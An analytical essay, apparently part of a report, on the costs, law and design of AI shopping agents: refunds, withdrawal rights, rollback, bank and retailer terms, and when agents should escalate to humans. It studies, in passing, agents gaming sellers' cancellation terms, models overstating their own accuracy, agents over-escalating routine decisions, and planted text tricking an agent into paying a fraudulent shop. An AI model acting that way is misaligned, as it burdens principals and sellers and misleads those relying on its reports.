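A perfect reviewer is better than refundable terms for the two larger purchases, but a reviewer with the same catch rate as Anthropic's testers is worse than refundable terms at every price.

The rule leaves out the cost of handling returns. If a return takes six minutes of an employee's time, which costs $6, a refund on a bad $20 purchase recovers a net $4 of the $10 loss, and the highest premium the firm should accept falls to 0.32%. At a premium of 0.5%, refundable terms then save money only on purchases above $32, still far below the $200 at which even a perfect review begins to save money.

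Even free refunds would not make the $5,000 purchases worth delegating. Nobody notices a fifth of the errors, and those would cost the firm an average of $10 per purchase, while delegation saves only $6 of time. Free refunds would raise the highest price worth delegating from $600 to $3,000, but with a 0.5% premium it would rise only to about $860.

Real premiums can be much larger. The couple going to Lisbon faced one of 7% ($3,050 instead of $2,850). Suppose their agent also errs 2% of the time, and a wrong booking loses the whole price. Even if they notice 80% of errors in time, protection against those errors is worth at most 1.6% of the price, or about $46. The 10% chance that they cancel for their own reasons justifies the $200 by itself only if they do so before the deadline about 70% of the time.

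### How sellers price the right to withdraw

Eidenmüller describes a withdrawal right as an option that the buyer may use because the goods disappointed him, because he found a better offer, or for no reason at all. He argues that in a competitive market, all buyers pay for that option through higher prices, whether they want it or not.

Suppose a seller needs $100 for a chair, and a returned chair is worth $65 to him after wear and handling. If all his customers resembled the invented firm, 1.6% of the chairs would come back (2% errors, 80% of them noticed). He could cover his losses by charging about $100.57, which is within the 0.8% extra that the firm would pay for the right to return. But if 9% of his chairs come back, he has to charge about $103.50, and the firm would rather pay $100 with no right to return. A 9% return rate is realistic, since US retailers reported returns of 8.77%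 of sales for 2012.

When all buyers are alike, the right to withdraw is worth having whenever the seller loses less by taking the chair back than the buyer loses by keeping it, however rare mistakes are. The premium is roughly the chance of a return times the $35 the seller loses on it, and the benefit is the same chance times the $50 the buyer avoids losing. Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, model a similar trade-off between letting buyers learn about goods after buying them and protecting sellers from the goods' loss of value. They find a plausible economic basis for the right, at least as a default rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Their buyers are unsure how much they will like the goods, much like a principal who first sees a purchase when it arrives.

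Actual buyers differ a good deal in how often they withdraw. Eidenmüller cites a finding that 10% of customers account for 40% of withdrawals, so they withdraw about six times as often as the others, who pay part of the cost.

Buyers may also use the right to withdraw more once the law guarantees it. *Fairness Crowded Out by Law* (Borges and Irlenbusch, 2007) reports that the share of goods sent back in Germany rose sharply after withdrawal from distance sales became a legal right, although most sellers had already offered returns. Before the law, buyers usually had to return goods at their own risk and cost. But in the paper's experiments, small return costs made little difference, and buyers seemed to exploit the right less when the seller had offered it voluntarily, which they saw as a friendly gesture.

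AI agents probably won't use a seller's lenient cancellation terms sparingly in return. An agent can order three sizes and send two back, or keep comparing prices until the last hour of the cooling-off period, then cancel and buy elsewhere. If many agents did this, sellers would have to raise prices or shorten the period. Principals who only wanted protection against mistakes would then pay more or have less time to cancel because of other buyers' bargain hunting.

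Refunds can also make a seller's advice more useful to an agent. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection*, show in a model that the advice becomes more credible when the buyer can cancel on good terms, because buyers return oversold goods. The same terms lead to too many purchases and returns. American shops tend to be generous with refunds, as Matthews and Persico (2005) noted in *Information Acquisition and the Excess Refund Puzzle*, though some deduct a small restocking fee. If two shops charge the same price and only one takes returns, the agent should use the one that does.

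### Negotiated deals and resold goods

A right to withdraw weakens a buyer's offer in a negotiation. The Lisbon tour operator would accept $2,000 for the week if the sale were final. Suppose he could resell the week for only $1,500 after a late cancellation. If he thinks there is a 10% chance the couple will cancel, his minimum rises to about $2,056. If their agent has a habit of booking several trips and keeping the best, and he puts the chance at 40%, his minimum is $2,333, and he will turn down the $2,300 they offered. The couple's need to approve the deal, by contrast, gave him a reason to ask for less. Because a right to cancel raises his price, their agent should ask for two prices, one final and one refundable, and compare the difference with the premium rule.

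A cooling-off period is riskier for the buyer if the seller can also cancel. A seller whose agent had agreed to sell below cost could back out, but so could one who had found a buyer willing to pay more.

The seller can also recover less as time passes. A seller can resell a returned chair, but a concert ticket returned the night before the show is nearly worthless. Sellers of tickets and hotel rooms therefore have good reason to set early cancellation deadlines, and someone must notice an agent's error before the deadline to cancel the purchase.

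A buyer who resells goods can lose the right to return them. Suppose a firm's agent buys ten laptops for a client, and the firm delivers them a week later. If they are the wrong model, the firm cannot send them back until the client returns them. If the supplier and the firm each allow 14 days for returns, the firm's right expires a week before the client's. A client who returns the laptops in that last week leaves the firm with the loss. The firm can avoid this by negotiating a longer return period with its supplier or giving its client a shorter one.

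### How often people use cooling-off rights

The premium rule depends on the chance that someone notices an error in time, and the 80% above is a guess. The best evidence of that chance comes from American cooling-off rules, most of which give buyers three days to cancel certain contracts. Lawmakers introduced them in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly to protect people from pushy door-to-door salesmen.

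In 2010, Jeff Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that seemed subject to rules giving customers three days to cancel (Sovern 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*). Of the 200 that answered, 155 gave customers written notice of this right. Of those 155, 35% said that customers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Most of the businesses were home improvement contractors and the rest were gyms. Those willing to answer may have been more honest than average.

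A right to cancel can work even when few purchases are cancelled. If a firm's agent got 2% of purchases wrong and the firm caught and cancelled 80% of those, it would cancel only 1.6% of its purchases. The share of people with a reason to cancel who do so is a better measure than the overall cancellation rate. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. None of those who had bought at home, at a sales party or at work had used the cooling-off rule. Only 28 buyers were less than very satisfied, and only seven reported being dissatisfied before the goods arrived. For 81.8% of buyers, the goods arrived after the three-day cancellation period.

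If one buyer in four notices in time, as those numbers loosely suggest, the most the invented firm should pay for refundable terms falls from 0.8% to 0.25% of the price. The one-in-four figure is only a rough guess based on 28 people, and 63% of those who did nothing said they were not that dissatisfied. But the timing problem is general. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) reports Sovern's view that buyers often realise they want to cancel only when it is too late, so a period that begins on delivery is worth much more than one that begins at signing.

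Sovern offers a more favourable reading in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), suggesting that sellers may offer better deals because buyers could cancel. Low use would then be a sign of success. He thinks it equally possible that the periods do no good. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered the relevant question in his survey said the right had cost them nothing or very little, which is unsurprising because buyers rarely use it.

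Some buyers don't know they have the right to cancel. Of the sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Other buyers keep what they already have. Sovern cites an experiment in which researchers gave mugs to some people and chocolate bars to others. About nine in ten declined to swap, although they had not chosen the item themselves. A principal may well keep his agent's purchase for the same reason. In the 1981 survey, 27% kept quiet to avoid offending the salesperson, but a principal will not have that worry because the agent can send the cancellation.

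The default when the buyer does nothing seems to matter a lot. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, reports that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. A principal can get a similar prompt by having the agent report every purchase with its cancellation deadline and ask whether to keep it.

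How often the principal reviews the orders matters as much. If the forty overpriced orders in Darapaneni and colleagues' example were spread evenly over 30 days and the vendor accepted returns for 14, about 19 would still be returnable at the monthly review. A weekly review would catch every order in time to return it. Clustered errors help the principal, because finding one bad order leads him to the rest.

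### Undoing an agent's actions in software

Agents also change files, calendars and databases, which software may be able to restore to an earlier state without asking a seller. Researchers call this *rollback*. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows, which a program can reset, from the changes it has made to the outside world, which may be irreversible. The principal bears most of the cost of rollback, because he has to store copies of earlier states and pay for the discarded work.

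Several tools help an agent that has gone wrong partway through a task. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory and its computing environment together, and keeps a record of the failed attempt. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback if it gives a reason, and it restarts with a note of what went wrong. That note is important when money is involved. If a system resets an agent's memory to just before a payment that has already gone through, the agent may pay again.

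Payments remain hard to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback, and even fewer could undo outside effects such as payments. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes compensating actions, such as a refund, in its definition of rollback, but only "if available".

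*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the principal can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A refundable booking is at best compensable, because it takes a further step, at a known cost, to reach a result the principal accepts. A leaked message is irreversible. When Shane Mac's agent posted bank balances on Slack, he could delete them, but his colleagues had already seen them.

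Undoing an agent's action can cause further damage. In one set of experiments, an agent edited a file, a second person edited a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. This erased the second person's work in all four test files. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it changed nothing and left the decision to a human. An agent that undoes its entry in a shared purchasing spreadsheet by restoring an earlier copy could likewise delete a colleague's order.

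Whether an action can be undone also depends on where it happens. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An agent that uses a tool's name to judge whether an action can be undone will therefore get some cases wrong.

Agents now receive even cruder labels. Many connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard whose hints mark tools as, for example, read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their five classes and found that none corresponds to "compensable". Their own draft list called 13 tools compensable, but the hints placed 11 of them among the irreversible tools and two among the restorable ones. A rule based on these hints that requires approval for irreversible actions would stop an agent from making many cancellable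 bookings without approval. The draft list is also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its ratings with suggestions from an AI system, he agreed with 75 and moved 67 to a more serious class.

### Chains of linked purchases

Undoing a purchase is harder when other purchases depend on it. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* to solve this problem in databases. A saga splits a long transaction into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the idea to agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the task, so a model that misread the task may also write the wrong compensating actions. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions, and a separate undo agent works backwards through it.

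A saga can recover only the money that sellers will refund. Suppose the couple's week in Lisbon consists of a non-refundable flight for $1,100, a refundable hotel for $1,400 and a refundable transfer for $100. If the agent books the flight first and then finds the hotel full, the couple are left with a flight they may not want. If it books the flight last and the flight has sold out, it can cancel the hotel and the transfer. Booking in this order doesn't help if the agent books the wrong week, because the couple can then recover at most $1,500 and lose the $1,100 they paid for the flight.

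Even when every booking in a chain is refundable, each cancellation can fail. If each one succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all the cancellations succeed 86% of the time in a chain of three and 60% of the time in a chain of ten. The deadlines may also differ. If the transfer company needs 48 hours' notice and the hotel needs a week's, the couple have to find the mistake at least a week ahead to get everything back.

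## The law on undoing an AI agent's purchase

When the seller's terms allow no cancellation, the principal can only turn to the law, which by default favours the seller. A purchase binds the principal if the agent made it within the authority the principal gave it. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a purchase beyond those limits can still bind the principal if the principal's own conduct gave the seller good reason to believe the agent was authorised. The Davos organisers could have argued that Heyneman gave them such a reason by letting an agent text people on his behalf.

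In the United States, the main statute on purchases by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under section 14, programs can form a contract for the people who use them even if nobody knew of or reviewed what the programs did. The Act calls such a program an *electronic agent*, and its official comment describes it as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. Because a tool has no authority to exceed, a buyer may find it harder to disown a purchase made by software than one made by an employee. The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset rules, and they expected that courts might read the definition differently if software learned to act autonomously.

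### Section 10 of the Act

Section 10 deals with errors in electronic messages between buyer and seller. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* gives the version in force in that state, which has four parts:

- **Agreed checks.** Suppose the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and one follows it while the other does not. If the second party would have caught the error by following it, the first may cancel the effect of the mistaken message.
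- **Human error.** An individual may cancel if he made an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, and that agent gave him no opportunity to prevent or correct it. He must notify the other side promptly once he learns of the error, take reasonable steps to return what he received, and not have used or benefited from it.
- **Everything else.** Other errors fall under the parties' contract and the general law, including the law of mistake.
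- **No opting out.** The parties cannot change the human-error rule or the application of the law of mistake by contract.

The human-error rule is meant for someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, where software accepts the order without showing it to them again. According to the official comment, reprinted in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error*, the rule doesn't apply if a confirmation screen gives the shopper a chance to correct the error. Most online shops show such a screen, so the rule helps few shoppers even when they type the order themselves. It protects only individuals, so a firm can't use it.

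### Whether section 10 covers the agent's own mistakes

Some commentators think the human-error rule also protects buyers from mistakes by their own agents. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, discuss a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They write that users can reverse the transaction if the assistant gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and that the assistant's provider cannot avoid this with a disclaimer. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise advises providers to add confirmation prompts because users might otherwise cancel purchases.

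There is a case for this reading, because the rule is meant to make those who deploy the software include a chance to catch errors, and a shopper has no more control over the design of his assistant than over a shop's website. One could also argue that the assistant is its developer's electronic agent, so a shopper who gives it a muddled instruction has made an error in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person".

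The official comment contradicts the main part of this reading. It limits the rule to errors made by individuals and classes an electronic agent's own error as a "system error", which falls under the agreed-check rule or, failing that, the law of mistake. Official comments do not bind courts, but the text supports this one because it requires an error "made by the individual". A person who asked for one mug made no error if his assistant ordered 100. The argument about muddled instructions also has a gap, because section 10 concerns messages between the parties to a transaction, and the developer of a general-purpose assistant is usually not a party to the sale. It is hard to see why a shop that did nothing wrong should lose the sale because another company's software had no confirmation screen.

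The rule fits better when the seller supplies the assistant. Suppose a shopper tells Amazon's Rufus to buy a blender from Amazon once the price falls to $400, when he meant $40. He made the error while dealing with the seller's agent, so he can cancel if Rufus gave him no chance to correct it. If he said $40 and Rufus paid $400, the software made the error, and he would need another argument for canceling.

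The agreed-check rule may be more useful to people who delegate purchases because, according to the comment, it covers machine errors as well as human ones. Suppose a user signed an Agent Payments Protocol mandate for one pair of trainers, the agent ordered two and the shop skipped its check of the basket. The user could argue that the shop would have caught the error by following the agreed procedure. A court would first have to accept that the protocol counts as a security procedure between the two parties and that a wrong basket counts as an error "in a transmission" between them.

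### The law of mistake

Most errors by a buyer's agent therefore fall under the ordinary law of mistake. Under the usual American test, as Stern and Greenwood set it out, a mistaken party can escape a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, materially disadvantaged him, and was not a risk he bore. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

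Whether a mistaken purchase can be undone often depends on whether the seller knew of the mistake or had reason to suspect it. A shop that receives an order for 100 self-heating mugs for a private flat may have reason to suspect an error, but a hotel that receives a booking for 19–26 May has no reason to suspect that the guests wanted the week before. The law of mistake is therefore most likely to undo errors of amount, many of which a spending cap also catches. It is least likely to undo errors of choice, such as the wrong dates, which a cap misses. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an assistant that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas. They ask whether the hotel should have noticed the error if the assistant's note mentioned the Texas conference.

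The buyer also has to show that he did not bear the risk. Under the general rule, a party who knows his knowledge is limited and goes ahead anyway may bear it, and a seller can argue that anyone who lets an agent shop unsupervised has done this. Stern and Greenwood leave the question open and describe the law as largely untested. A household can't count on winning this argument over a $300 order, which is worth less than an hour or two of a lawyer's time.

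### Card and bank rules

American payment rules mainly protect people from theft. Federal law caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and defines such use as that by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Cardholders can also dispute certain billing errors, such as charges for goods that never arrived. If an authorised agent buys the wrong shoes, the purchase fits neither category, because the cardholder gave the agent the card and the seller delivered what it ordered. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, reports that several major banks agree and warn that customers may have to pay when an AI they authorised misunderstands them.

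Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers, and it gives less protection to customers who delegate. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave his card or login to the person who made it, unless he had told the bank that this person could no longer use it. The regulation's official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds his authority. The commentary was written with relatives and co-workers in mind, and it is unclear whether a program, or the company that runs it, counts as a "person". According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), regulators have told banks that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

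The rules protect cardholders better when an outsider exploits the agent. Bretton Auerbach, a startup founder, warned in CBS News that a phishing site could trick an agent into entering a card number. If the thief then uses the number himself, he has no authority, so the ordinary protection should apply. If planted text leads the agent to pay a fraudulent shop, the cardholder has a weaker claim that the payment was unauthorised but can dispute the charge if nothing arrives.

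### The banks' new terms

In autumn 2026 several large American banks added terms on customers' AI agents to their contracts. In November Citi (2026) added a section to its online banking agreement that cautions customers against giving third-party AI agents access to their accounts. If a customer does so, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, including actions based on misread instructions and actions beyond the authority the customer gave, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The same applies if the agent leaks the customer's login to somebody else.

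Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces similar terms from November 24. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report, adds that customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof of this, and show it to the bank on request. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove he told the agent to stop but it carried on.

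These terms extend an older rule to software. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had given access to their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend". But few customers can judge how often a program misreads an instruction, so it is harder to decide whether to trust one with an account than to decide whether to trust a sister.

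JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citi do not allow outside agents to log in with a customer's password, though they permit some read-only access to account data, the National Law Review reports. An agent that logs in this way has all the customer's permissions, and the bank cannot cap the agent's spending separately or tell afterwards whether the agent or the customer made a transfer. From December 19, PNC will bar customers from authorising third-party agents to start payments without the bank's consent, according to Webnews' *Le banche ora lanciano l'allarme per l'utilizzo dell'AI sui conti correnti*. The banks also have a commercial motive, because agents could move household savings to accounts that pay more interest.

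Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that bank terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection. Where federal law treats a transfer as unauthorised, a clause declaring it authorised should not defeat the customer's claim. Citi's clause on leaked logins is the most likely to run into this limit, since the federal rules were written to cover thieves who obtain a login by fraud. When an agent simply misunderstands the customer, federal law offers so little protection that the banks' terms change less than the headlines suggest. The Citi and Wells Fargo terms apply to online and mobile banking, so when an agent pays a shop with a card number, the card agreement applies instead.

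### Target's terms

Since March 22, 2026, Target's terms have treated purchases by an AI agent that a customer authorises to shop there as "transactions authorized by you", TechSpot reports. The customer must review what the agent does and promptly report anything they believe is unauthorised, according to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*. Target also does not guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances", according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms.

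Street (2026) describes the change as applying the same rules to an agent's purchases as to the customer's own. If so, a shopper whose agent bought a shirt in the wrong size has to pay for it, as TechSpot concludes, but can then return it like anyone else. He loses only the argument that he never bought it, which matters most for goods that Target would not take back.

### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

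American Express, by contrast, covers some errors by AI agents under its Agent Purchase Protection, which it announced on April 14, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) lists the conditions. The card must be a US credit card that the company issued itself. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send it a purchase request that the cardholder has authenticated. If the purchase deviates from that request, the cardholder first tries to return the goods, where possible. American Express then covers the full amount and other reasonable charges that the error caused.

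American Express may refuse claims when the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can verify the error if an agent buys size 9 trainers when the cardholder asked for size 8. The user who wanted concert tickets "close to the main stage" probably has no claim if the seats are far back. The policy therefore covers roughly the same errors that code could have caught before the payment, and excludes most errors that need judgement to identify.

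When American Express published these conditions, it described the protection as coming "in the future", and the specification for registering agents was still under development. Kiplinger nevertheless calls American Express the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. In an article about an agent that orders the wrong underwear, Mastercard says it is working out with its partners whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should pay.

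### Signed mandates as evidence

All these rules depend on what the customer asked for, which is hard to prove when they typed it into a chat. According to eCommerceNews Australia, the task is to establish what the customer told the software to do and whether the purchase matched. The signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol provide a record of those instructions, and so would the authenticated request that American Express requires.

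A mandate can help either the user or the shop. If the user signed for one pair at up to $200 and the shop charged him $229, the mandate supports him. If the agent wrote size 9 in the mandate and he signed without noticing, his signature supports the shop, and he is worse off than a shopper who signed no mandate and has a chat log showing he asked for size 8. Action logs can also help either side, since the Future of Privacy Forum suggests them to companies partly as a way to show that a user authorised the agent.

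A mandate shows what the user agreed to but does not specify who pays when the agent departs from it. In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar agrees with another critic that protocols such as this one contain too few commercial terms, and notes that Target wrote its own. If other large sellers do the same, a signed mandate will usually serve as evidence in disputes governed by the seller's terms.

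### The EU's right of withdrawal

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys at a distance, for example online, can withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, so it does not matter who made the mistake. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The consumer normally pays the return postage and for any loss of value from handling the goods more than he needed to inspect them. If the seller failed to inform him of the right, the period runs for up to 12 months longer. It is unclear whether a notice that only his agent read counts as informing him.

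Consumers in the EU can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove what they asked the agent to buy. Since June 19, 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, which an agent could use to cancel a mistaken purchase once someone points out the error. The United Kingdom kept the 14-day period in its own regulations after it left the EU.

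The exclusions cover many of the purchases where an agent's error costs most. Consumers have no right of withdrawal for hotel rooms, car hire, catering or leisure services booked for a specific date, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this can include concert tickets bought through a ticket agency. The right does not cover passenger transport, such as flights. The Directive also excludes custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly and sealed hygiene products once opened. Businesses do not have the right, so the invented firm could not use it even if it were in Europe.

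If the couple who wanted a week in Lisbon lived in Germany and their agent booked the wrong week, they could not withdraw from the flight, hotel or transfer bookings, but they could return the suitcase the agent ordered for the trip. If they had bought the trip as a package, separate EU rules would let them cancel before departure for a reasonable fee, which rises as the date approaches.

### Which purchases need prior approval

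These rules change the approval threshold derived earlier because they change how much of the price the buyer loses to an error. Suppose an EU household has an agent that errs on 2% of purchases, and a review costs €2 of somebody's time and catches every error. If an error costs the household the whole price, as with a non-refundable hotel, approval is worthwhile for purchases above €100. If the purchase is instead a parcel that the household can return for €10, and the household notices 80% of errors in time, an error costs €8 plus a fifth of the price on average, and the threshold rises to €460. If the household notices only 25% of errors in time, the threshold is €130.

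| Purchase | What the buyer can recover if the agent erred | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods, consumer in the EU or UK | The price, less return postage, within 14 days | Above about €460 if the household checks parcels |
| Ordinary goods, consumer in the US | Whatever the shop's return policy allows | Depends on the policy |
| Flights, dated hotels, event tickets | Whatever the seller's terms allow | Above about €100 if non-refundable |
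| Custom-made goods | Usually nothing | Above about €100 |
| Business purchases | Whatever the contract allows | As for the invented firm |
| Transfers from a bank account through a shared login | Usually nothing | Always, or no access at all |

The thresholds are based on the figures above and would be higher with a less careful reviewer. An agent with access to a bank account could lose the whole balance, and Kiplinger relays advice to give the agent read-only access or a separate account with a limited balance.

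Approving a purchase can also make it legally harder to undo. Stern and Greenwood argue that a customer who had the chance to correct an error and did not take it has arguably adopted the purchase as his own. Someone who approves the final basket can hardly claim afterwards that it deviated from what he authenticated, so he may also lose the kind of cover that American Express describes. That is a fair exchange if he reads the basket, but if he approves nearly everything, as the coding testers did, he catches few errors and gives up his best argument about the ones he misses.

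He can reduce that disadvantage by approving the request instead of the basket when the request is easy to verify, as with the trainers. If the agent then departed from the request, the record would show that the agent made the error. For a purchase that needs judgement, such as a hotel, he still has to check the booking itself before the agent pays.

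## Agents that ask a human when they are uncertain

An approval threshold sends every purchase above a set price to a human, however sure the agent is. Under escalation, the agent chooses which purchases to send, so it can place a routine $300 order on its own and ask about a $20 order that looks odd. The human then reviews fewer purchases and may still catch more errors, provided the agent is unsure about the purchases that are actually wrong.

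### Doubt about the request and doubt about the result

Suppose the couple ask their agent for "a week in Lisbon in May". The agent may not know which week they want. Or it may know they want 12–19 May but be unsure whether the booking site, which shows dates in an unfamiliar format, has recorded that week. Only the couple can say which week they want, but the agent can usually check the recorded dates by reading the confirmation page.

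The two doubts also lead to different questions. The couple can answer "Which week?" in a few seconds, and their answer removes the doubt. If the agent asks "Is this booking right?", they have to check its work, which helps only if they notice the mistake.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* similarly distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. In its example, an agent submits receipts from a business trip, and the company's system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly limit that the agent doesn't know. The agent can look up the limit in the expense policy and only needs permission to open the shared drive where the policy is stored.

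Many agents that report their confidence give a single figure, which mixes doubt about the request with doubt about the next action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a prompt that makes the agent report separately, at each step, how much of the request is missing, from 0 to 1, and how confident it is in its next action. If the first figure is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask the user for clarification.

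He tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find a product that matches a description. In half the tasks he deleted details such as colour or material. An agent that asked about one of these vague tasks received the full description. For all five language models he tested, reporting two figures identified the vague tasks better than reporting one.

Most of the models were still poor at it. GPT-5.1 asked questions on roughly one in ten of the vague tasks, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were on tasks that had nothing missing. GLM-4.7 did best, with questions on 83% of the vague tasks, and 69% of its questions were justified. The study combines these two percentages into an F1 score. Four of the five models scored lower than an agent that asked about every task would. That agent would score about 0.67, because it would catch all the vague tasks and half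 its questions would be justified.

### The escalation rule

How sure the agent needs to be depends on what a question costs and what an error costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule from these two costs. Acting costs the principal (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error on average, where *p* is the chance that the agent is right, so the agent should ask when

so the agent should ask when

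***p* < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)**.

This is the approval rule for a perfect reviewer, solved for the agent's reliability instead of the price. If each question costs $2, the invented firm's cut-offs are as follows.

| Price | Loss from an error | Ask if less sure than |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | 80% |
| $300 | $150 | 98.7% |
| $5,000 | $2,500 | 99.92% |

If an agent reports 98% confidence in every purchase, and 98% is its true average accuracy, it asks about every purchase above $200. The approval threshold derived earlier has the same effect, so the firm gains nothing by letting the agent choose when to ask. Escalation does better than a fixed threshold only if the agent's confidence is lower on the purchases it gets wrong.

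Suppose instead that the agent is unsure about 50 of its 1,000 purchases a month. Of those 50, 15 are bad, so it is 70% likely to be right about each. Only five of the other 950 are bad, so it is about 99.5% likely to be right about each of those. It still makes 20 errors a month, but it now asks a human about the doubtful purchases, 45 at $20 and four or five at $300. It also asks about all ten at $5,000, because at that price even 99.5% confidence is not enough to skip asking.

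The table compares this agent with three that always report the same figure. All four get 2% of purchases wrong, and the employee catches every error he is shown.

| What the agent reports | Questions a month | Cost of asking | Loss avoided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 98% | 100 | $200 | $770 | $570 |
| 70% for doubtful purchases, 99.5% for the rest | about 60 | $119 | $838 | $719 |
| Always 99.9% | 10 | $20 | $500 | $480 |
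| Always 75% | 1,000 | $2,000 | $950 | −$1,050 |

The agent that always reports 98% is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But its confidence can't help decide which of several purchases at the same price to escalate. A principal who checks only whether an agent's average confidence is accurate could therefore adopt a confidence-based escalation rule that in practice just escalates purchases above a certain price.

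DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. The increase can depend on the direction. In the table, the overconfident agent costs the firm $90 a month more than the accurate one, and the underconfident agent costs it $1,620 more, because nine-tenths of the firm's purchases are too small to justify asking a human. Overconfidence could be ruinous for a firm that made only $5,000 purchases, while underconfidence would cost it nothing.

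### The thresholds of eight language models

An agent that receives no rule still has to decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured where eight language models drew the line. They used records of five kinds of human decision:

- whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking
- whether a lender approved a loan
- whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer preferred
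- which group of people a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident

The last of these was a side check, and the models asked for help with it in 68–100% of cases, as one would hope.

For each case, the model received a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It predicted the outcome, saw its own prediction and then either acted on it or handed the decision to a human. The researchers repeated this with hints of different accuracy and defined a model's threshold as the accuracy at which it handed over half of its decisions.

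The last column below shows how bad an error would have to be, relative to a question, to justify each threshold. A model with a threshold of 81%, for example, behaves as if an error were about five times as bad as a question.

| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
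| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none high enough |

A threshold over 100% means the model would ask more than half the time even if the hint were always right. The figures come from straight lines fitted to noisy data, so small differences between models mean little. The large differences show no consistent pattern by model size or maker. The bigger Qwen model asked more readily than the smaller one, but the bigger GPT-5 model asked less readily than the smaller GPT-5 model.

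The models had no information about costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a buying agent that used one threshold for every purchase would work badly for the invented firm, where an error costs as much as asking five questions on a $20 purchase, 75 on a $300 purchase and 1,250 on a $5,000 purchase. An agent that is 98% sure would make all three purchases without asking if it had GPT-5-nano's threshold. If it behaved like Llama 3.3 70B, it would ask about most of the $20 purchases, spending $2 each time to avoid an average loss of 20 cents.

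The researchers also estimated how accurate each model believed it was. They removed the hint, and if the model then asked as often as it had with a 90% hint, they inferred that it believed it was 90% accurate. This inferred belief was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The average inferred belief ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while actual accuracy was 75–80%.

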